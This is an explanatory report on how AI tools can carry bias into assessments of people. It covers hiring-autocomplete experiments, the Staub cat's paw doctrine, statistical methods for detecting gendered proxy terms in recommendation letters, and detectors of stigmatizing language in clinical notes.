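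Reviewers can follow a wrong suggestion even when they can see the source. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were categories rather than prose, and the review found no direct test of whether fluent text makes people more deferential.

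Automation bias is the habit of relying too much on automated output and discounting evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. Organisations control the interface and accountability, so they could, for example, show the original assessment before the summary or require the reader to record which passage supports a criticism. No one appears to have tested either measure on assessments of people.

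### When the model suggests the words

Some tools influence an assessment while a person is still writing it. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) ran an experiment with 672 participants. Each participant read two equally strong résumés for a financial analyst's job, from "Jennifer" and "John". They then wrote about 150 words on each candidate without being able to look back at the résumés, while an autocomplete tool running on GPT-4o suggested short phrases. The phrases for John were always neutral. Those for Jennifer were neutral ("organized and responsible"), stereotypically feminine ("friendly and approachable") or stereotypically masculine ("confident in financial analysis"), depending on the participant's randomly assigned group.

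Participants had to request suggestions at least eight times but could ignore them all. They accepted 73% of those about Jennifer and 77% of those about John, and edited only about a tenth of what they accepted. Around 40% of the words in the finished evaluations came from the model. Compared with neutral suggestions, masculine suggestions added about three competence words per hundred to what people wrote about Jennifer, and feminine suggestions added about three warmth words. Most participants seemed unaware of the study's purpose.

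The effects on judgement were weaker than the effects on wording:

| Outcome | Neutral suggestions | Feminine suggestions | Masculine suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to hire Jennifer | 41.5% | 39.7% | 44.6% |
| Chose Jennifer as more enjoyable to work with (people) | 149 | 158 | 126 |
| Average salary offer, John minus Jennifer | $984 | $671 | $356 |

The hiring differences were not statistically significant. More people trusted Jennifer to lead a difficult project after masculine suggestions than after feminine ones (98 versus 75), but neither result clearly differed from the neutral condition. The clearest change in attitude was that people found Jennifer less warm and less pleasant to work with when she sounded competent, which the researchers read as a possible backlash.

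Liu and colleagues report that masculine suggestions eliminated the salary gap, but the evidence for this is thin. The gap was statistically significant with feminine and neutral suggestions and not with masculine ones, but that doesn't establish that the gaps differed, and the researchers report no direct test of the difference. The gap was also smaller with feminine suggestions than with neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. People who accepted more suggestions did not make consistently different offers or choices.

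To make the suggestions more gendered, the researchers gave the model a version of Jennifer's résumé in which they had altered her internship supervisor's letter to stress either warmth or competence. Participants never saw the altered version. Most of the slant probably came from a list of phrases in the prompt, so the letter's own contribution is unknown. But in a real system, a reviewer could launder somebody else's opinion by accepting suggested phrases that derive from that person's letter and signing them as their own. A later reader would then believe that two people had found Jennifer "approachable" when only one had.

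### The cat's paw rule

American employment law has dealt for decades with cases in which biased information reaches an unbiased decision-maker. Lawyers call these "cat's paw" cases, after a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts from a fire, then takes them and leaves the cat with a burnt paw. The biased supervisor corresponds to the monkey and the neutral decision-maker to the cat.

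The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist, and two of his supervisors resented his military duties. One gave him a written warning for breaking a rule that, according to Staub, did not exist. The other later reported that he had violated the warning. Linda Buck, the hospital's head of personnel, was not hostile to reservists. She relied on the report, reviewed Staub's file and fired him. A jury awarded him $57,640. An appeals court overturned the verdict because Buck had made some enquiries of her own, and the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court.

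Under the Court's rule, an employer is liable if a supervisor, out of hostility to a person's protected status, does something intended to cause an adverse employment action, such as dismissal, and proximately causes it (the link must be reasonably direct). A supervisor intends the result if they want it or believe it is substantially certain to follow, but it is not enough that the result was foreseeable. The case arose under a statute protecting members of the armed forces. The Court described that statute as "very similar" to Title VII, the main federal law against race and sex discrimination at work.

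The hospital argued that Buck's own investigation should protect it, but the U.S. Supreme Court refused to adopt a fixed rule to that effect. A biased report can remain a cause of the dismissal if the investigator considers it without finding that the dismissal was justified apart from the report. The Court also objected that the hospital's view would let an employer shield itself by isolating a personnel officer from the supervisors and having that officer decide from the file.

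### Applying the rule to a summary

An officer who decides from a model's summary is even more isolated than one who reads the file itself. Suppose a manager writes a false review to get a woman dismissed because she is a woman, and a personnel officer dismisses her after reading a summary of it. The summary probably doesn't break the chain of causation between the manager's bias and the dismissal. The Court held that a human decision-maker's independent judgement does not automatically break it, and a program that condenses the review seems even less likely to do so. Checking the summary against the review would not help the employer much either, since the facts in both come from the same manager.

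Intent is usually harder to prove when the language is coded. A manager who habitually describes women as needing direction may feel no hostility and may hope the comment will get the employee more support. The employee would then lack proof that the manager intended the harm, and perhaps proof of a discriminatory motive too. In *Beware the Sharp Claws of the Cat's Paw*, an analysis of the ruling, employment lawyer Huxoll raises the case of a supervisor who is alleged to be biased but insists that the aim was to correct the employee's behaviour. The Court did not have to resolve such a case, because Staub had evidence that his supervisor wanted to "get rid of" him.

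| Situation | Likely result under the cat's paw rule |
|---|---|
| A manager writes a hostile review to get a woman dismissed, and the decision-maker reads only a summary | Employer probably liable |
| A manager uses coded language from habit, with no wish to harm | Claim probably fails for lack of intent |
| A hostile referee at another organisation writes a damaging letter | Uncertain, because the referee is not the employer's agent |
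| A fair review becomes more doubtful in the summary because the model reacts to a woman's name | Claim probably fails, because no supervisor intended anything |

The rule would not cover Anna's supervisor, whatever the supervisor's motives, if the letter went to a new employer. The Court's reasoning depends on the supervisor acting for the employer, and it contrasted such a person with a "mere witness". The Court did not decide whether the rule applies to a biased co-worker with no authority, and lower courts have since disagreed about co-workers and outsiders.

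Justice Alito, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, would have held the employer responsible when the decision-maker rubber-stamps a recommendation, or has warning of possible bias and fails to investigate. A summary that removes a hostile tone would make that warning less likely. Under the majority's rule, the decision-maker's ignorance is no defence, so an employer gains less from such a summary.

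No court appears to have ruled on whether the cat's paw rule covers a language model's summary. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), a law-review essay on AI hiring tools, cites *Staub* only by analogy, to argue that a recommendation can cause a rejection even when a recruiter formally makes the decision.

### Claims that don't depend on intent

A disparate impact claim under Title VII is more promising for a person harmed by unintended bias, because it covers practices that disproportionately harm a protected group whatever the motive. The person does not have to prove that someone deliberately trained an algorithm to be biased, which Páez (2021) describes as difficult. As Chang notes, the Supreme Court held in 1982 that one discriminatory step in a selection process can be unlawful even if the overall result is balanced, and a summarizing tool could be such a step.

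But proving disparate impact requires evidence about many people, and the gaps in wording that researchers have measured are mostly small. A rejected candidate has only their own summary. Federal help has also shrunk. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, took down its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and an executive order that April made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority for federal agencies. Neither step changed the statute, so individuals can still sue.

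The existing cases concern screening. OnLabor, a labour-law blog, reports that the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle claims that its software automatically rejected older applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who had been rejected for more than 100 jobs sued the software supplier, Workday, instead of the employers. A federal judge dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue, on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The judge has since let the age claims proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide, including claims about features that only recommend candidates to a recruiter. Chang expects the case to take a few more years to reach summary judgment, when a judge can decide it without a trial.

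Chang would treat a supplier as an agent if recruiters almost never override its recommendations, but not if they weigh those recommendations as one input among several. This test is easy to apply to a score or ranking, because someone can count the overrides. A summary contains no recommendation to override, so a court would need other evidence of how much it influenced the reader. California's 2025 regulations avoid part of this problem by defining an agent as anyone who performs a function traditionally exercised by the employer, including through an automated system.

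Many US state measures require human review or forbid AI from being the sole decision-maker, according to the University of Miami Business Law Review. Such a rule would apply to software that rejects Anna for a low score, but it would do little about a committee that reads only her summary, since the committee already provides human review.

The European Union's AI Act instead places duties on "high-risk" systems before anyone has proved discrimination. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and the evaluation of workers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act exempts some tools that only prepare material for an assessment, but not those that profile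 people. A program that gives Anna 2 out of 5 for independence almost certainly profiles her, though the supplier of a program that only condenses her letter could argue that it does not.

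## Statistical methods for finding proxy terms

An organisation can check its letters or notes for coded language by counting words from a lexicon, but a lexicon contains only words that someone thought to list, and few lexicons would include "netball". To find group-linked words that nobody has listed, researchers compare everything written about one group with everything written about another. This produces a list of candidate words, and deciding which of them matter is harder than producing the list.

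### Counting words

The simplest measure is the difference in how often a word occurs per 100,000 words about each group. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, applied a version of this to US senators' speeches about abortion in 1999 and 2000. "To" came out as a leading Democratic word and "the" as a leading Republican one, because the rates of very common words differ by large amounts through chance alone. Ratios instead favour rare words. Republicans' odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times Democrats' odds, which is informative about the debate, but their odds of using "April" were 7.4 times Democrats' odds.

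Monroe and colleagues recommend a log-odds ratio with a prior. For a word $w$ and groups A and B, the estimate is

$$\hat\delta_w = \log\frac{y_w^A+\alpha_w}{n^A+\alpha_0-y_w^A-\alpha_w} - \log\frac{y_w^B+\alpha_w}{n^B+\alpha_0-y_w^B-\alpha_w}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the number of times the word occurs in texts about a group, and $n$ is the total number of words in those texts. The prior adds $\alpha_0$ imaginary words to each side, of which $\alpha_w$ are the word in question, usually in proportion to how common it is in some larger collection. This pulls every estimate towards no difference, and it affects rare words most. Dividing the estimate by its approximate standard error gives a z-score:

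$$z_w = \frac{\hat\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_w^A+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{y_w^B+\alpha_w}}}.$$

Suppose "compassionate" occurs 60 times in 100,000 words about women and 30 times in 100,000 words about men, with a prior count of 10 for the word and 10,000 overall. The log-odds difference is log(70/109,930) − log(40/109,960) ≈ 0.56, and z is 0.56/√(1/70 + 1/40) ≈ 2.8. Two more invented words show why the z-score is the better guide:

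| Word | Uses about women | Uses about men | Prior count | Log-odds difference | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5,050 | 4,950 | 500 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| compassionate | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| sailing | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.95 | 1.3 |

The word "the" has the largest difference in frequency and "sailing" has the largest ratio of frequencies, but only "compassionate" has a difference that chance would rarely produce. In the Senate speeches, a prior based on speeches about all topics replaced words like "the" and "of" with "infant" and "brutal" among the top Republican words.

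The z-score treats each use of a word as separate evidence. If every letter that called someone compassionate did so five times, the real standard error would be about twice the calculated one. Counting the letters that contain a word instead of counting every use avoids this problem.

### Chance and confounding

Chance would produce a z at least as far from zero as 2.8 only about once in 210 tests, so that value looks convincing for a single word. But a researcher who tests a vocabulary of 5,000 words should expect about 24 of them to reach it even if writers described men and women identically.

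The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of words tested, which here would require a z of about 4.4. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the selected words. It would keep "compassionate" only if it selected about 470 words in total. A researcher with plenty of letters can also use half of them to choose candidate words and the other half to test only those words.

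More data won't fix confounding. Suppose "compassionate" occurs 90 times per 100,000 words in letters about paediatricians and 10 times in letters about surgeons, whatever the person's gender. If paediatricians account for 62.5% of the text about women and 25% of the text about men, the overall rates are again 60 for women and 30 for men. The word would then indicate a specialty that more of the women chose. Seniority can confound the comparison in the same way. So can the letter writer, if a professor who calls everyone "delightful" happened to recommend mostly women.

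Field, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, showed how much matching similar people changes the results. Without matching, the words most typical of men's biographies included "season", "League" and "club", because more of the men were athletes. The researchers then paired each woman's biography with that of a man who shared as many of her Wikipedia categories as possible, giving rarer categories more weight. After matching, the sports words were no longer at the top of the list, and most of the top words were openly gendered, such as "himself" and "wife".

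Matching can reverse a result. Before matching, articles about Asian Americans were longer on average than those in the whole comparison group (738 words against 711). After matching, they were shorter than the articles about similar people (792 words against 854).

Matching gets harder as the number of confounders to hold equal grows. In *Deconfounded Lexicon Induction for Interpretable Social Science*, Pryzant, Shen and colleagues (2018) instead look for words that improve a prediction beyond what the confounders alone can achieve. One of their two methods first predicts the outcome from the confounders, then uses the text to correct that prediction, and keeps the words that contribute most to the correction. They tried it on 189,486 consumer complaints, looking for words associated with a prompt response regardless of the financial product. Ordinary regression picked the initials of laws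 that apply to particular products, while their method picked words such as "ma'am", "honor" and "submitted". For reference letters, the outcome would be the candidate's gender and the confounders would be specialty, seniority and writer.

No method can adjust for something nobody recorded, such as time spent with frightened patients.

### Predicting the group from the text

The classifier method uses the whole text, so it can detect combinations of words that counting individual words misses. A researcher removes names, pronouns and other explicit markers from the letters, trains a model to predict the person's group from what remains, and tests it on letters it has not seen. If the model predicts the group better than chance, the letters still contain proxy terms.

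Asking experienced readers cannot replace statistical methods. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) found topics that were significantly more common in hospital notes about Black patients or about White patients. But when 42 physicians in the study tried to tell patients' race from ten nursing notes, most said their answer for every note was a complete guess.

Monroe and colleagues object to using classifiers to study how groups speak, because party affects a senator's choice of words, not the reverse, and because everyone already knows the senator's party. The objection has less force for proxy terms, because the concern there is whether a reader or a program could work out the group from the words, which is what a classifier tests.

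A classifier does not show which words gave the group away. Researchers often estimate that with SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations), which divides a prediction among the words in the text. For word $i$ in a text of $n$ words,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all the words, $S$ is any set of the other words, and $f$ is the model's prediction when it has only those words to go on. The formula averages how much the word changes the prediction over every order in which the words could have been added.

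Suppose a letter has only two informative words, "compassionate" and "pediatric". A model puts the chance that the letter is about a woman at 31% with neither word, 41% with "compassionate" alone, 45% with "pediatric" alone and 49% with both. "Compassionate" adds 10 points if it is added first and 4 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 7 points. "Pediatric" adds 14 or 8, so its value is 11. The two values add up to the full 18-point rise.

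SHAP explains the model's guess whether or not the guess is right. If the model is barely better than chance, so are its reasons.

### Residency letters without names or pronouns

Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, applied the classifier method to 8,992 letters for applicants to a large US anesthesiology residency programme, 2,787 about women and 6,205 about men. The letters had placeholders instead of the applicants' names. The researchers then changed every explicitly male word on two published lists to its female counterpart, including titles, family words and terms such as "fraternity", so that all the letters read as if they were about women. Neutral pronouns would have left ungrammatical sentences, which might have been a clue to gender.

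They trained three models on 80% of the letters, tuned them on 10% and tested them on the rest. DistilBERT and RoBERTa are small language models from 2019, and Llama 2 is a larger one from 2023. With the pronouns left in, DistilBERT identified gender correctly 99.9% of the time. Without them, its accuracy was 63.3%, and that of the other two models was about 61%.

Because 69% of the letters were about men, a program that ignored the text and always answered "male" would have been right 69% of the time. All three models did worse than that. Alexander and colleagues call the models' accuracy well above chance, which would be true if half the letters were about women. The study's abstract gives a figure of "up to 68%", which is also below 69% and is higher than any result in its tables for letters treated this way.

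Accuracy is a poor measure when one group is much larger, and the researchers rightly gave more weight to the macro F1 score. For each gender, F1 combines precision $P$ (the share of the letters given that label that deserve it) with recall $R$ (the share of that gender's letters that the model finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two genders. A classifier that always answers "male" scores 0.408, because its F1 for women is zero. One that guesses at random, answering "male" 69% of the time, scores 0.50. DistilBERT scored 0.577.

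The letters carry a weak signal of gender. DistilBERT labelled 40% of the women's letters and 26% of the men's as women's. With about 900 test letters, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. But when it labelled a letter as a woman's, it was right only 41% of the time, compared with 31% for a blind guess.

Even this may be an overestimate, because the researchers split the letters at random into training and test sets, and applicants usually submit several. If an applicant had letters in both sets, a model could have learned to associate an unusual project with the applicant's gender in training, then used that association in the test. Keeping all of an applicant's letters in the same set would have prevented this.

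The letters' topics seem to explain much of the signal. The researchers sorted the sentences into 251 topics and trained another model only on which topics each letter mentioned. It reached a macro F1 of 0.55, not far below DistilBERT's. Combining the topics with DistilBERT gave 0.58, no real improvement. All the applicants wanted to enter the same specialty, so the choice of specialty could not serve as a clue. Eberhardt and colleagues also found that terms for research interests were among the strongest predictors of gender in economists' letters.

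### Which words gave gender away

Alexander and colleagues used two methods to look for the responsible words. With one of them, SHAP, they linked "humanitarian", "delightful", "wonderful" and "children" with women, and "respectful", "military", "combat" and "humble" with men. Some of these words express opinions, and others describe what the applicant had done.

The other method was TF-IDF, or term frequency–inverse document frequency. It scores a word highly if it is frequent in one document but appears in few others:

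$$\text{tf-idf}_{w,d}=\text{tf}_{w,d}\times\log\frac{N}{\text{df}_w},$$

where $\text{tf}$ is the word's frequency in document $d$, $N$ is the number of documents and $\text{df}$ is the number that contain the word. TF-IDF works well for telling thousands of documents apart. But the researchers joined all the women's letters into one document and all the men's into another, and Monroe and colleagues had warned in 2008 that the logic breaks down with only two. Any word in both documents gets log(2/2) = 0. The published scores aren't zero, so the program presumably used a common variant that adds a constant. In that case the ranking is close to a plain difference in frequency, with its bias towards common words.

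| Word | Score in women's letters | Score in men's letters |
|---|---|---|
| outstanding | 0.127 | 0.111 |
| research | 0.122 | 0.108 |
| compassionate | 0.037 | 0.033 |
| leadership | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| respectful | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| humble | 0.014 | 0.021 |

The list also contains "medical", "good" and "time". The adjective most strongly associated with women was "identifi", apparently a fragment of the placeholder that replaced identifying details. It doesn't reflect how professors see women, but a classifier could still use it.

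These words don't fit the usual stereotypes very well. "Compassionate" leans towards women, but so do "outstanding" and "leadership", while men are more often described as humble and respectful. This is a good reason to search for proxy terms as well as count words from a predefined list. However, the scores have no significance tests.

The researchers also tested individual words by hiding each one and counting how often DistilBERT changed its answer. They used only letters that the model had classified correctly before they masked the suspect words and incorrectly afterwards. Hiding "leadership" changed "male" to "female" about nine times and "female" to "male" three times, so they concluded that the word pushes the model towards "male", even though it was more common in the women's letters. Of the ten words they list from the TF-IDF search, four are more common in one gender's letters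 but push the model towards the other gender in this test. A model can use a word differently in different contexts, but with counts this small the disagreement may be noise. The study is fair evidence that some trace of gender remains after pronouns are removed, but it doesn't reliably show which words carry it.

### Masking the suspects

Alexander and colleagues then masked the ten leading nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender, about 60 words for each method, and retrained the models. Each cell gives accuracy, then macro F1:

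| Letters | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit markers changed | 0.633 / 0.577 | 0.610 / 0.553 | 0.612 / 0.561 |
| SHAP words also masked | 0.597 / 0.550 | 0.585 / 0.550 | 0.690 / 0.408 |
| TF-IDF words also masked | 0.610 / 0.563 | 0.555 / 0.530 | 0.685 / 0.407 |
| Always answering "male" | 0.690 / 0.408 | 0.690 / 0.408 | 0.690 / 0.408 |

After the SHAP words were masked, Llama 2's macro F1 fell by 15 points, but its accuracy rose. Its scores exactly matched those of a program that always answers "male", so it no longer distinguished between the letters. This doesn't by itself show that masking worked, because although the masked words may have been the only cues the model could use, training on letters full of blanks may also have simply failed. Masking 60 randomly chosen words of similar frequency would have helped to separate these explanations, but the published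 comparisons include no such control.

The effect on the other two models was slight. DistilBERT's macro F1 fell by at most 2.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance on 900 letters. RoBERTa's average recall for the two genders rose from 0.55 to 0.57 when the SHAP words were masked. If the trace of gender is real, it is probably spread thinly over many words, so deleting a short list won't remove it.

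### Proxy terms that a model adds

Gender can be much easier to recover from text that a language model has written. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service and had models write a résumé from each profile under 20 men's and 20 women's names. The men's and women's résumés were therefore based on the same qualifications, and a blind guess at gender would be right half the time.

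The researchers removed the names and personal details and merged gendered job titles, so that "Beraterin" (a female consultant) became "Berater". They trained a simple classifier on some of the résumés and tested it on the rest, using 30 different splits. It identified the gender of the deleted name in 82.5% of résumés by GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% of those by the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3. The same method could barely distinguish résumés whose deleted names were Turkish from those whose deleted names were German.

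The clearest proxy for gender was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, which the models used more often in résumés with women's names. In résumés with men's names, GPT-4o-mini more often used the gendered word for a specialist, and Gemini more often used "Profi". None of these words is an insult or a compliment, and a lexicon of coded language would not include them.

A summarizing model that sees the name on a letter could leave similar traces in its summary, although this experiment did not test summaries. If so, deleting the name from the summary before the committee reads it would not remove those traces. Leininger and colleagues suggest that applicants leave names out of the prompt. They also stress that recovering gender from a text does not show that anyone discriminates, since the next reader may ignore "Fachkraft".

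### A two-part test

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, require two things before they say that a program uses a proxy. Some quantity inside the program must be strongly associated with the protected group, and it must influence the output. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, calls these capacity and use. For words in assessments, the two conditions become a practical test. A term is a potentially harmful proxy if

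1. it predicts the group among people with similar records, and
2. replacing it changes the model's output.

The first part needs the matched comparisons described above, and the second is a wording test on the suspect term. With invented results for a scoring model, the verdicts might be:

| Term and replacement | Predicts gender among similar people? | Changes the mark? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
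| "netball" → "team sport" | Yes | No | Harmless with this model |
| "children" → "patients" | No, once specialty is equal | Yes | Not a proxy for gender |
| "pleasant" → "easy to work with" | Yes | Yes | Potentially harmful |

Both parts can be misused. Tschantz warns of "proxy fishing", in which an auditor tries so many subgroups and measures that almost any feature ends up associated with almost any group. Deleting a word to test its influence can also break the sentence, and the marks may change because of the broken sentence instead of the missing word. It is safer to replace the word with a neutral phrase, and to run the unchanged letter several times to see how much the marks vary anyway.

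Replacing one word at a time can miss a proxy when another term in the text carries the same information. If a letter mentions both netball and a women's college, a model that responds to gender may give the same mark after "netball" is replaced, because the college still indicates that the candidate is a woman. It makes sense to replace all the suspected proxies together first, and to test them separately only if the mark changes.

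The test can detect a problem that comparing group averages would miss. In a hypothetical example from Datta and colleagues, a bank approves loans for people in mostly white postcodes. To hide this, it also approves people elsewhere who have shown little interest in borrowing. Approval rates no longer differ by race, but the bank still uses postcode as a proxy for race.

A term can pass both parts and still be legitimate. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the variant behind sickle cell anaemia. The result is associated with race and properly changes the diagnosis, but it would be odd to call it a proxy for race. Datta and colleagues' software finds proxy uses in a model and can remove them, but only those that a person has judged inappropriate.

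Some lawyers would also ask why the term affects the score. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), Prince and Schwarcz count something as proxy discrimination only if the feature is useful because of its link with the protected group, not if the link is a coincidence, though the candidate loses a mark in either case. A researcher can get some evidence on this by stating the candidate's gender and repeating the replacement. If replacing "netball" no longer changes the score, the model was probably using the word to guess gender.

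### What deletion costs

A term that fails the test can be deleted before the model reads the letter, but this may remove useful information. The facts most relevant to a decision may also reveal the group, a point that *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) takes from Barocas and Selbst. In the residency letters, military service and humanitarian work both helped to reveal gender, and a programme might reasonably want to know about either.

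The TF-IDF list of masked words in that study included "outstanding", "leadership", "anesthesia" and "research", so the phrase "outstanding leadership in anesthesia research" would have lost every word except "in". Alexander and colleagues accept that masking hides good qualities and important experience, and that people might struggle to read the result. They suggest instead using such tools to warn reviewers that a letter contains a lot of gendered language, which would leave the letter intact.

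Deleting a term can also hurt the group it is meant to protect. "Outstanding" was more common in the women's letters, so removing it from every letter would have taken more praise from women than from men.

How much information is lost by replacing a proxy term with a neutral one depends on the term. Using one German word for "specialist" in every résumé loses nothing. Changing "netball" to "a team sport" loses little, unless the candidate captained the national side. A judgement such as "needed direction" has no neutral synonym, because it means the assessor had doubts about the person.

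## Detecting known kinds of stigmatizing language

Published guidelines describe many of the words and attitudes that clinicians should avoid in their notes, so a hospital can search for those directly. Researchers have built three kinds of detector. A lexicon with context rules looks for listed words and skips some harmless uses. A classifier learns from notes that people have labelled. A language model receives a definition, sometimes with examples, and checks whether a note fits it.

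### One word in three detectors

The word "control" made up about a third of the lexicon matches in the Irvine drafts. Take two invented sentences:

> Her blood pressure is under good control.

> She refuses to get her blood pressure under control.

The first sentence is neutral, and the second blames the patient. A lexicon that contains "control" flags both. A rule to ignore the word near "blood pressure" removes the false alarm but misses the second sentence. A narrower rule could ignore only "good control", but someone has to think of each such case, and many terms need rules like this. *Identification and Analysis of Context-Specific Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes* examined 21 commonly cited terms in samples from 80 million notes and found that only five were almost always stigmatizing.

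Some stigmatizing wording can't go in a lexicon because it is wrong only for some patients, such as the pronoun "he". In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, annotators labelled 754 notes, about half of them on gender-expansive patients, a term that covers transgender and non-binary people. Of the notes on these patients that contained a stigmatizing description, 75% explicitly misgendered the patient.

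A classifier learns a weight for each word or pattern. In its simplest form, logistic regression, it adds up the weights to get a total $z$ and converts it to a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the starting value is −0.5 and the weights are +0.4 for "control", −1.2 for "good" and +2.0 for "refuses". The first sentence gets $z = -1.3$, a probability of 21%, and the second gets 1.9, or 87%. But "She refuses salt, and her blood pressure is under good control" gets 0.7, or 67%, because this classifier ignores word order. Models such as RoBERTa use word order and can learn the difference if the training notes contain enough similar cases.

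The CARE-SD tools combine a lexicon with classifiers. According to *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools*, their developers began with 18 stigmatizing labels, such as "junkie" and "noncompliant", and 6 markers of doubt, such as "claimed" and "insists". They used word-similarity software and GPT-3.5 to suggest more terms, and clinical and public-health annotators removed the unsuitable ones. Annotators then labelled sentences containing the remaining terms to train the classifiers. Precision was 75% and recall 84% for stigmatizing labels, while precision was 86% and recall 71% for doubt markers. The developers built the tools on intensive-care notes from one Boston hospital, and the later study used notes from the same hospital, so these figures don't show how well the tools work elsewhere.

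A language model can take account of the whole passage without any training on labelled notes, but it needs a definition. Singh gave the model four categories:

- Discrediting language questions the patient's account without justification, for example with "claims" or "allegedly".
- Judgmental language implies a moral failing, for example "non-compliance" with no reason given.
- Stigmatizing or labelling language reduces a patient to a condition or a negative adjective, such as "belligerent".
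- Stereotyping applies an assumption about a group to an individual.

The prompt also lists exceptions, including "active smoker" and "ill appearing", which have medical uses. The model has to copy each offending phrase exactly, explain its choice and rate the overall intensity from 0 to 10. None of the four categories covers "under good control", so a model that follows the prompt should flag only the second sentence, as judgmental. The rule on discrediting language is harder to apply, because the model should flag scepticism only if clinical evidence doesn't support it, and a discharge summary may not include that evidence.

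### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision depends heavily on how common the language is. Suppose 2.5% of a hospital's 20,000 notes contain stigmatizing language, the rate that Himmelstein and colleagues reported, and its detector has 95% sensitivity (another name for recall) and 95% specificity (the share of clean notes it correctly leaves alone):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
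| Stigmatizing | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Clean | 975 | 18,525 | 19,500 |
| Total | 1,450 | 18,550 | 20,000 |

Only 475 of the 1,450 flagged notes, or 33%, are true cases. In general, if a share $p$ of notes contains the language,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity})(1-p)}.$$

If half the notes were stigmatizing, the same detector's precision would be 95%. Many published tests use samples close to that balance. At this hospital, raising specificity to 99% would increase precision to 71%, a far larger gain than perfect sensitivity would bring.

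A detector can still be useful for finding notes to review when only a third of the notes it flags contain stigmatizing language, since staff would read 1,450 notes instead of 20,000 and find nearly all the true cases. It would soon annoy doctors if it interrupted them with alerts. The hospital also shouldn't report the 7.25% of notes flagged as its rate of stigmatizing language, since that is almost three times the true rate.

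Checking recall takes a lot of reading. The 25 missed notes are among 18,550 unflagged ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 740 notes to find one that was missed.

### A trained model at a second hospital

In *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models for addiction care*, Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026) compared all three kinds of detector on stigmatizing language about substance use. They searched about 2 million Boston intensive-care notes for terms that the US National Institute on Drug Abuse advises against, and found 42,641 notes with at least one. They screened these notes semi-manually, using criteria such as whether a term was in quotation marks or came from the patient, and an addiction specialist reviewed notes that didn't meet all the criteria. They found the terms harmless in 4,089 notes, such as one describing a "junky" cough. They then added about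 34,000 notes without any listed terms and treated them all as non-stigmatizing.

The language model was Llama 3 8B. Scores are macro F1:

| Detector | All test notes | Test notes with a listed term |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.680 | 0.340 |
| Llama 3 with guidelines in the prompt | 0.890 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3 trained on labelled notes | 0.970 | 0.896 |

The keyword search did surprisingly badly. Every note labelled stigmatizing contained a listed term, so a search that flagged every note with such a term would have caught them all. It would have wrongly flagged only the roughly 1,600 test notes that used a term harmlessly, giving a score of about 0.86. The program split notes at spaces and compared one piece at a time, so it may have missed multi-word phrases and any word followed by a comma. The trained model would still outscore a search that caught every term, but by less than the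 gap in the table.

Sethi and colleagues then tested the trained model on intensive-care notes from the University of Wisconsin. It scored 0.978 on 4,144 notes, half of them stigmatizing, and 0.759 on all 288,130 notes, of which 0.72% were stigmatizing. These two scores imply that only about 36% of the notes it flagged in the full set were stigmatizing. The score fell mainly because the full set had far more non-stigmatizing notes that the model could wrongly flag.

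The researchers also labelled the second hospital's notes by the same process, so the test there shows that the model can apply one set of labels to another hospital's notes, but not that it finds stigma the list omits. The addiction specialist reviewed apparent false alarms and found that 10 of the trained model's 93 and 22 of the prompted model's 186 were real cases. The team presents "alcoholic cirrhosis" as one of the trained model's discoveries, but it is among the most frequent stigmatizing terms in the team's own data.

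Asking the detector to explain its flags is not a reliable way to check them. When the researchers asked the trained model to explain those 93 flags, it reversed its answer on 45.

### Examples, prompts and model size

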